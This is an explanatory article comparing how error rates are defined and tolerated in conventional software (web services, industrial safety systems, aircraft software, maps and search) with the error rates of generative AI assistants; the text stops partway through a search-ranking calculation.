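# Tolerable error rates in conventional software and in generative assistants

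## What an error rate measures

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs, uses or operating hours in which the system is wrong. Engineers use error rates to decide whether software is fit to serve a website or to shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. People now also apply them to generative assistants, which are products built on a language model that write answers or carry out tasks. Examples include chatbots, the AI summaries above search results, and agents that edit files or make purchases for a user. Conventional software, such as maps, classic search engines, online shops and aircraft controls, follows written rules or retrieves and ranks stored records.

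An online shop that charged one customer in fifty the wrong price would treat it as an emergency, while a chatbot that gets one answer in fifty wrong may be among the best available. Comparing the two fairly is hard because the reliability figures quoted for shops and chatbots often measure different things.

### What "99.9% reliable" can mean

A website operator who claims 99.9% usually means availability, the share of time the service is up. Google's *Availability Table*, part of its published guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, converts 99.9% into 8.76 hours of permitted downtime a year. Availability does not measure the quality of the responses the service gives while it is up.

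Google mostly measures availability by the share of requests that succeed instead of by hours of uptime. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that with servers spread around the world, some part of a service is nearly always up, so downtime means little. A service with 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 and still meet a target of 99.99%, or 2,500 at 99.9%. Even a successful request can return a poor answer. When Google Search is overloaded, it searches a smaller part of its index and gives users somewhat worse results instead of an error page, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*.

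An assistant's error rate usually refers to how often its answers are wrong, such as one wrong answer in 1,000 questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on tasks that people find easy, defines reliability as consistently correct output and excludes server stability, so a chatbot can be available all year and still be unreliable.

Safety engineers count dangerous failures, the ones that could leave a safety system unable to do its job. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* explains how IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades systems by these failures. The standard counts them per demand if demands come no more than once a year, and per hour if demands are more frequent or continuous. An emergency shutdown system, which sits idle until something goes wrong, would fail dangerously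 about once in a thousand years if it faced one demand a year and worked on 99.9% of them. A flight control system with a 0.1% chance of dangerous failure per hour would fail about every six weeks of operation, far too often for even the weakest grade in the standard.

Readers can therefore learn little from a percentage alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. It also needs a denominator. They use test records from four companies whose self-driving cars left autonomous mode a total of 479 times on Californian roads between late 2017 and late 2019. Ranking the companies by number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

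An error rate also does not distinguish minor errors from serious ones. In Google's example of a contacts application, a bug that stops profile pictures from loading is an annoyance, while one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger could justify taking the whole service down, even if both affect the same number of requests.

### Faults that repeat and errors that vary

A fault in rule-based software usually recurs on the same input. If a shop's tax table holds the wrong rate for one region, every order from that region is taxed incorrectly until someone corrects the table. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, which Rausand defines as a failure tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the procedures or the like can remove. Revising one rule or dictionary entry in a language-processing system can therefore fix many failures at once, as *Do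 It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out.

A generative assistant uses a language model to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so it can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Developers cannot correct an error by changing a single table or line of code, because it arises from the joint effect of billions of numerical weights. They can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a check on its output, but they can rarely be sure that they have removed a particular error without affecting anything else.

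Setting a model's "temperature" to zero reduces randomness by making it pick the likeliest word at each step, but some variation remains. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Causes of the remaining variation include rounding in computer arithmetic and the load on the servers.

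*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model answers the same question correctly once and incorrectly another time. With random sampling off, this happened in 0.2% to 4.9% of paired runs with identical wording. Rewording the question usually had a larger effect. In a test with sampling on, two answers from the small open model Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same, and 17.2% of the time when the wording changed but the meaning did not. Map search can also give different results for equivalent wordings, but users don't expect "cancel my order" and "please cancel the order" to have different odds of success.

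The contrast is a matter of degree, however. Engineers call a fault that reappears under fixed conditions a Bohrbug, and one whose causes are so complex that it looks random a Mandelbug. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites an analysis that classed 61.4% of 520 software faults from 18 space missions as Bohrbugs and 36.5% as Mandelbugs. Much everyday software is also statistical. A search engine estimates which page a user wants, and a map app forecasts traffic to predict an arrival time, so correcting a rule in the software would not make every estimate right.

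Assistants make some errors repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models got about 97% of single attempts right. If each attempt had failed independently, the models would have completed a run of 16 attempts without error about 60% of the time. They did so 85.8% of the time, which means that the errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The test's designers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so none of these figures describes ordinary use. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors in chat-trained models, similarly reports that in 68.4% of such errors the model kept producing the same invented name or thing when sampled ten more times.

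Two models with the same score can pose different dangers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 a medical question about a pregnant woman with a suspected infection, and shuffled the order of the answer options. One version changed its answer with the order. The other always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A user who asks twice may catch the first kind of mistake but will almost never catch the second. Many automatic detectors have the same weakness because they look for disagreement among repeated answers. *The Alignment Paradox* measured how often one such detector rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. It did so 78% of the time for models before chat training and 51% of the time afterwards, which is close to chance.

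### Errors that give no sign

A crashed page or a failed payment is obvious, but a silent error is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. For example, a map shows a café that closed last year, and the visitor learns this only on arrival. Safety engineers classify the two separately. Rausand divides dangerous failures into those that diagnostic tests or normal operation reveal and those that remain hidden, which is why operators of safety systems also run periodic tests to look for hidden faults.

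Assistants usually state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, partly because of how developers grade their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". If a guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Training models to score well on such tests therefore favours guessing.

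Instead of guessing, an assistant can abstain by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. A more cautious version declines 15 of them, of which the old version would have got 8 wrong and 7 right. The cautious version gives 83 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 10% to 2% of all questions, or to 2.4% of the answers given, but the user loses seven right answers. Some tests also publish a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In this example, that rate falls from 100% (10 of 10) to 12% (2 of 17).

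Evaluators also have to choose whether to count a non-answer as a failure. Pan and colleagues count stopping or referring the matter to a person as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because their questions are harmless and elementary. Each rule suits its purpose, but error rates computed under different rules are not comparable.

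A system can also attach a confidence level to each answer it gives. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If an assistant labels 100 answers "90% sure" and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, anyone who relied on the label instead of checking has accepted 30 errors while expecting 10. Ordinary prose contains no such label, so researchers have to obtain the number another way. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists asking the model for a probability, training a separate estimator, and sampling answers to the same question repeatedly.

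A user cannot tell from calibration alone which answers to check. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and labels every answer "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but the label does not help the user find the ten wrong answers in a hundred. To be useful for this, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, a property that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent agents, but discrimination had generally improved on only one of their two sets of tasks.

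Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is for the task. People can trust a system too little, as when they re-add every column after using a calculator, or too much, as when they file an assistant's legal citations without reading them. Following earlier research on automation, *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) also takes the stakes of the task into account. It treats an output as accurate enough if it serves its purpose without frequent and burdensome checking.

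### One user's errors and a provider's total

The same product can seem reliable when judged by how often one user meets an error and unreliable when judged by the total number of errors. Google's service handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% success rate. A user who makes ten requests a day will meet a failure about once in 2.7 years and may never notice, but the service fails 250 times a day, or about 91,000 times a year. If an assistant with the same traffic were right 98% of the time, that user would get a wrong answer every five days on average, and the assistant would give 50,000 wrong answers a day.

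An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose two assistants each have an error rate of 1%. The first gets every question wrong one time in a hundred, so its mistakes are spread thinly across its users. If the second gets one question in a hundred wrong every time, it misleads everyone who asks that question, and users who compare answers will find that they agree. A person deciding whether to use the product may reasonably consider only how often it will be wrong for them and how much those errors would matter, while a regulator or a public health body has reason to care about the total number of errors and who is harmed by them.

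How much errors matter depends on what happens to the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it runs unattended. Reviewers, though, need time, money and skill to find out whether an output is right.

Some people argue that assistants should be as reliable as the software people already depend on. Others argue that an assistant only needs to do better than whatever its user would otherwise have turned to, which might be a search engine, a tired colleague or nothing at all. On the second view, the tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which using the system is still better than the alternative, for a specified use and a specified party. The debate also concerns whether people and regulators hold assistants to a different standard from conventional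 software, whether they should, and what the standard should be for a given use.

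## What safety and service standards demand of conventional software

Safety standards set stricter limits on failures that could do more harm, while operators of online services choose their own targets. The safety limits range from nearly one failure in ten uses, for the lowest grade of industrial safety system, to one in a billion flight hours, for a failure that could destroy an airliner.

### Industrial safety systems

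IEC 61508 grades electronic safety systems at four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists the permitted rates of dangerous failure per demand. Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) also lists the hourly rates.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
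|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The risk reduction is the factor by which the safety system makes an accident rarer. If the pressure in a tank became dangerous once every ten years, and a SIL 2 shutdown system failed on one such occasion in 500, the tank would burst about once in 5,000 years. If a burst every 200 years were acceptable, a factor of 20 would be enough, and the plant would need only SIL 1.

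An assistant that gets one answer in fifty wrong would fall within the SIL 1 range if each question counted as a demand and each wrong answer as a dangerous failure. It still would not qualify, because the standard also requires measures to avoid and control errors, which become stricter with each level. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a guide from a maker of industrial controls, applies the hourly failure limit to the entire safety-related system, not just its software. In a shutdown system, that would include the pressure sensor and the valve as well as the computer between them.

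Engineers can use records of similar parts to calculate how often the sensor and valve will fail. Software has no such record of wear and breakage, so the standard relies heavily on recommended development and testing techniques. Daniels and Tudor note that the standard recommends one of these, statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, where it is hardest to do.

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

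In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits how often "failure conditions" may occur, with stricter limits for those that do more harm. A failure condition is a harmful effect on the aircraft or on people, whatever combination of faults and mistakes causes it.

A separate document, DO-178C from the industry standards body RTCA, covers the software. The FAA accepts it as a way of showing that aircraft software is fit for use. It sorts software into levels A to E by the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. The last column below shows how many objectives developers had to meet at each level under the previous edition, DO-178B, as counted in Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

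| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives (DO-178B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
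| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

A seat-back film system can therefore crash on every flight without exceeding any limit in the table, as long as it cannot affect anything else on board.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

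The calculation started from the record of existing aircraft. European guidance, as Rushby describes it, justifies the figure in the same way, as the level each failure condition must meet to keep overall safety from getting worse. So the strictest well-known target for a computerised system was originally based on a comparison with existing aircraft, which were already very safe.

Meeting the number is not enough for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and the FAA will not accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience suggests the failure can happen. It also states that the figures are not its goals for the accident rate.

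### What DO-178C asks of software

DO-178C sets no limit on how often a program may fail. According to *AC 20-115D*, the FAA's advisory circular on its use, the standard consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence developers must produce. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, review the results, and control every version. People outside the development team must do some of this work, and the amount depends on the software level.

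One Level A objective requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. One test has both conditions true, another has the aircraft high with the gear up, and a third has it low with the gear down. Testers must derive the tests from the written requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that this also exposes vague requirements and code that no requirement explains.

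Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Readers can easily mistake a software level for a failure rate. A table in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists a rate beside each level, but the rate belongs to the failure condition.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier edition of its guidance that has since been withdrawn, explains that nobody can feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in software after design and testing. It therefore directs manufacturers to DO-178 for software and reserves probability calculations for the rest of the aircraft.

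### The rule of three

Software does not wear out, and a program that gives the right output for one input under fixed conditions will keep doing so. Its failures are still partly random, because nobody knows when it will next receive an input that it handles wrongly. In principle, engineers could therefore estimate its failure rate by running it and counting failures, but this takes a long time.

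Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

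p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three in statistics, a tester who sees n correct answers in a row can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 correct answers and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses the same arithmetic. Its figures are 3,000 failure-free demands at safety integrity level (SIL) 2, 300,000 at SIL 4, and 3 billion failure-free hours for a SIL 4 system that runs continuously.

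The rule also depends on conditions that software often fails to meet. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times, then produces a wrong output because its counter resets to zero. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, would run for about 35,000 hours before its first failure if it started on 1 March 2016, with no earlier sign of the problem. Testers must also use inputs that resemble those of real use, recognise wrong outputs, and start again whenever someone changes the program.

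### Why shortcuts do not reach one in a billion

Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If testers ran 10,000 copies continuously, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli, both NASA engineers, thought ten copies was about the most anyone could afford for expensive flight computers.

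Engineers can also extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they fix it. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

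In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find frequent faults first and leave rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust it.

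A third approach borrows from hardware, where engineers install several units so that the system keeps working if one fails. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours.

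That result depends entirely on the versions failing independently, and programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Les Hatton later analyzed the data and found that voting among three versions still reduced failures five- to ninefold on average, according to Daniels and Tudor. Extra versions can help, but multiplying their separate failure rates doesn't justify a claim of one in a billion. Testers would again need centuries to measure how often highly reliable versions fail together.

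### The case for putting a number on software anyway

Littlewood and Strigini accept that tests cannot confirm such low rates, but they object to exempting software from numerical targets when engineers assess every other risk numerically. They also don't consider the aviation target of one failure per billion hours excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

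Leaving software out of the calculation can also mislead engineers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the backup 1 in 100. Analysts sometimes assign the software an implausibly low rate, such as 1 in 10³¹, which makes C look like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C, so the engineers should work on that pair first.

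Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, argues that testing can often support modest reliability claims. About 4.6 million successful tests support a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence, under the assumptions behind the rule of three. Testers can sometimes try every possible input to a small program. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could check them all in less than a day.

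Daniels and Tudor reject statistical models for most software because they do not believe the probability of failure stays constant. This disagreement matters for programs with modest targets, but much less for those with the strictest targets, since both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate one failure in a billion hours.

### How well the development process works

More evidence that a program is correct does not obviously mean that it will fail less often. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, offers a way to connect them, drawing on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino. He treats a good development process as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The chance of failure then has two parts:

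P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect and require enough random testing to show that its probability of failure is below about 1 in 1,000. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely.

Rushby doubts that the process is good enough to deliver a failure rate of one in a billion hours by itself. Several serious incidents involved software with far less than a billion hours of use, so he suggests that the real rate might be around one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively. If that testing accounts for a 1,000-fold improvement, the process might leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that Level A software is imperfect. By these rough estimates, much of aviation's safety record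 could come from something other than the software standard.

As of 2011, no aircraft crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error. Rushby credited this record partly to experienced companies, thorough accident investigations and an industry that changes its designs slowly. He also observed that essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, and none from programming mistakes. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software worked as its designers had specified, but it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

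### Targets for whole systems

No one expects a single program to fail only once in a billion hours on its own. In an example from the FAA's guidance, two fairly ordinary parts reach that figure together. A hidden fault disables one part for at most a thousandth of the time, and the other fails about once in a million hours. If the faults are independent, they will coincide about once in a billion hours.

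Running two identical copies of a program does not protect against a design error, since both will make the same mistake on the same input. Aircraft designers can instead add a different kind of backup or a simple monitor that shuts out a system whose output breaks a safety rule. The aircraft then loses a function, which is often less dangerous than a malfunction. Rushby reports that the FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

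Comparing a chatbot's error rate with the one-in-a-billion figure therefore means comparing a component with an entire system. A fairer comparison would include everything between the chatbot's answer and any harm, such as a pharmacist who checks a suggested dose, and would account for how often the pharmacist misses a mistake. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so its guidance relies on clear warnings and manageable tasks instead.

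### Error budgets for online services

Operators of online services have far more freedom. Google's engineers set a "service-level objective", such as 99.9% availability over 30 days, and call the permitted shortfall the "error budget". In this example, the budget is about 43 minutes of outage.

New features and other changes often cause failures, so Google's *Embracing Risk* uses the error budget to decide how quickly to release them. The team can keep releasing while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop until the service is back within its target. If a service hardly ever fails, the team may be moving too slowly or spending too much on reliability that users will not notice.

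Littlewood and Strigini describe a planned American air traffic control network in which the availability target for a key computer system allowed 3 seconds of downtime a year, compared with 8.76 hours at 99.9%. They add that total downtime may be the wrong measure for air traffic control, because frequent short outages, or certain wrong outputs, could be more dangerous than a rare long outage. Total downtime is the same for 43 one-minute outages as for one 43-minute outage.

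Anyone who argues that assistants should be as reliable as conventional software has to specify which software, because a film system, a website and a flight control system all follow written rules but have no common failure limit. Even systems with similar functions can have different targets. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because sophisticated technology that adds some risk of accidents can also protect the crew from an enemy. They also suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, since human surgeons also make mistakes and in some situations cannot operate at all.

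### Applying the process to a trained model

Many of DO-178C's practices do not depend on how the software was made, so the standard might seem to offer a way to approve a generative assistant without first proving a tiny error rate. A developer can write requirements for an assistant, keep records of its training data and model versions, link tests to requirements, and bring in independent reviewers. Rabanser and colleagues' measures of agent reliability could supply some of the evidence. DO-178B also allowed manufacturers to propose other methods if they served the same purpose as the original objectives, although Rushby complains that it seldom stated those purposes.

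A "safety case" gives developers more flexibility than a fixed list of objectives because they make a specific claim about safety and support it with an argument and evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a useful claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A developer could claim, for example, that a pharmacy assistant never displays a dose above the limit in an approved database. An ordinary program could enforce that limit, and engineers could examine that program with existing methods even if they could not examine the language model that way. This flexibility has risks. Rushby cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found its safety case worthless.

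These standards are harder to apply to the model itself. Aircraft developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, but no identifiable group of weights in a language model carries out the instruction "do not invent court cases". Testers would also learn little from code coverage, because a typical language model performs much the same sequence of calculations for every word. A single question could exercise most of the program without showing whether the next answer will be right. Writing complete requirements for an assistant that accepts any question would be even harder, and faults in flight software have tended to come from its requirements.

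Under Rushby's formula, the aviation approach works only if there is a good chance that the software is perfect. Current assistants are known to make mistakes, so their probability of imperfection is 1, and the development process cannot lower it. The process can still make errors less frequent, but testers have to measure by how much. Regulators assume that the nuclear protection software in Rushby's example is imperfect and ask for test results, and assistants are in the same position.

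Measuring an assistant's error rate doesn't take thousands of years of testing, because its errors are common. If it gets 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions wrong, the true rate for questions of that kind is probably between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Choosing questions that represent real use is harder, because one person wants recipes and another wants legal advice. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even ordinary software can be much more reliable for some users than for others, and that test results from one environment do not predict its reliability in another. Updates add to the work, since a result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

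Testers could approve a trained model for a task without understanding its weights if they could test every possible input and reliably check the outputs. With Ashmore's approach, they could test every input to a model that took only three 8-bit numbers and three flags. A general assistant accepts so many possible inputs that testers can only sample them, so any claim about its reliability has to state which uses the sample represents.

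## How often maps, search and online shops are wrong, and why people accept it

People who want assistants to be as reliable as "software" usually mean the apps on their phone, not flight control computers. Official error limits for everyday travel information are much looser than those for aircraft. American rules allow a state's traffic information service an error rate of up to 15%. European rules allow a new car to miss or misstate the speed limit for up to a tenth of the distance in its approval test.

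### Arrival times

Google Maps predicts arrival times accurately on more than 97% of trips, according to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020). Lau, a product manager at Google, does not define "accurate". *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer prediction model and reports that it cut bad outcomes by over 40% in cities like Sydney. A bad outcome is a prediction that misses the real travel time by more than some threshold, which the paper does not give.

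They do publish the typical size of the errors in four cities during one week of January 2021. They use the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives extra weight to large errors. It was 109 seconds in Singapore, 119 in New York, 138 in Los Angeles and 182 in Tokyo. Researchers in this field usually report averages of this sort, according to *MobilityDL* (2024), a review of machine learning on movement data.

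How many trips go wrong depends on how large an error counts as wrong, so a driver can't work it out from an average alone. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a root mean square error of two minutes, close to the New York figure.

| "Accurate" means within | Share of trips counted as wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 62% |
| 2 minutes | 32% |
| 4 minutes 20 seconds | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 1.2% |

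The same predictions could therefore score 38% or 99%. The table is not an estimate of Google's threshold, because real errors are less symmetrical. A crash ahead can add half an hour, while a clear road saves only a few minutes.

Lau reports that people drive more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps. If the average trip were 10 km, that would be 100 million trips a day, and with 97% of predicted arrival times accurate, 3 million trips would have an inaccurate one. A commuter who makes two trips a day would get an inaccurate prediction about every 17 days, and might well blame the traffic rather than the app.

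A neural network trained on past journeys makes these predictions, so this part of a map app is more like an assistant than a tax table. But an arrival time is plainly a forecast, so drivers do not expect it to be exact, and the app revises it as they go.

### Traffic reports and speed limits

American states must run services that report closures, dangerous weather and travel times on major roads. *Real-Time System Management Information Program* (2010), a rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, sets a minimum design accuracy of 85% and a minimum availability of 90% for these services. It does not apply to Google Maps. The states choose how to check accuracy, subject to federal approval. In a large metropolitan area, they must report a blocked lane within 10 minutes after the incident is verified. Elsewhere, they have 20 minutes.

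New cars in the European Union must have a system that works out the current speed limit from cameras, map data or both, and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* requires the system to find the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The requirement covers only undamaged, visible signs in reasonable weather, so a system that passes could do worse in snow or where hedges hide the signs.

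European regulators explain in the regulation that they do not require more because signs can be missing, vandalised or confusing, and the tests should not demand more skill at interpreting limits than an average human driver has. So they set this standard partly by comparison with the driver, and they left the driver responsible for obeying the real limit.

When the system has to assume a speed limit, it must show a question mark beside the number so that drivers know it is a guess and may be wrong. But when the camera misreads a sign, the wrong number appears without a question mark.

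### Routes that lead to disaster

Google's 97% covers arrival times. It does not measure whether the road is passable, and a wrong answer to that question can kill.

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied such cases through news reports because no official database existed. They found 158 separate incidents from 2010 onwards, in which 52 people died. Ninety were crashes, 31 left people stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours, including one by a group of skiers who set out for the Alpine resort of La Plagne and arrived in Plagne, 715 km away.

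The collection cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because Lin and colleagues do not know what share of all incidents they found and had no count of journeys to divide by. Newspapers may report fatal accidents more readily, which would exaggerate the proportion of deaths, but investigators may never learn that a driver who died alone was following a navigation device. Nearly all the reports came from five English-speaking countries.

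Not every incident resulted from a map error. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that was unnecessary for the journey. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

Among the reports detailed enough to identify a technical cause, the most common was missing or incorrect information about a road, with 64 incidents. Thirty of these involved the road's physical features, such as its width or surface, and 17 involved the height of a bridge or other obstacle. The maps usually showed the road in the right place but did not show that a bridge was too low for a lorry or that the surface turned to mud in heavy rain.

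Earlier research on everyday navigation found that imprecise positioning and devices that could not handle a deliberate detour often annoyed drivers. Neither problem appeared among the 158 incidents. A developer could therefore reduce the most frequent complaints and raise a map's overall accuracy without fixing the deadliest errors.

### The bridge at Snow Creek

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party through an unfamiliar neighbourhood in Hickory, North Carolina. His car went off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier, and he drowned. His family alleges that Google Maps directed him over the bridge, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

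The family sued Google and other defendants in a North Carolina court on 19 September 2023, according to their law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky (*Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners*, 2023). The suit alleges that a resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature twice in 2020 to report that the bridge was gone. The family says Google acknowledged both reports but kept the road on the map. They also argue that Google's own traffic data could have shown that nobody had crossed since 2013. These are allegations, not court findings.

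Two days after the filing, the news site SFGATE checked the route and found that the app still directed drivers over the bridge, according to a story republished by Hiru News. By 5 p.m. California time that day, the error appeared to be gone. Google expressed sympathy, told SFGATE that it aimed to provide accurate routes, and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

The map was one of several protections that failed. No barrier or warning sign stopped drivers from reaching the gap in the bridge. The State Patrol said no local or state body maintained the bridge, and the developer's company had dissolved, according to Digital Trends' *Google Maps directed man to drive off collapsed bridge, lawsuit claims*. Aircraft regulators would assess the map, the barrier and the driver's view of the road together. The night was dark and wet and there was no barrier, so the driver had little protection if the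 map was wrong.

### Search results

A classic search engine has no error rate comparable with a chatbot's, because there is no single correct way to rank results. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the animal or the car. If the first result is about cars, a zoology student has to look further down, but the ranking is not a false statement. If a listed page is wrong, most people would blame the page. Google's AI Overviews, which appear as written answers above the list, are easier to mark right or wrong.

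Engineers therefore measure how useful the order is. One common method asks people to grade each result, then gives less credit to results further down. It divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of the result's position plus one, and adds up the answers. Take three results that deserve grades of 3, 2 and 1. In the best order they score

3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76

and in the reverse order

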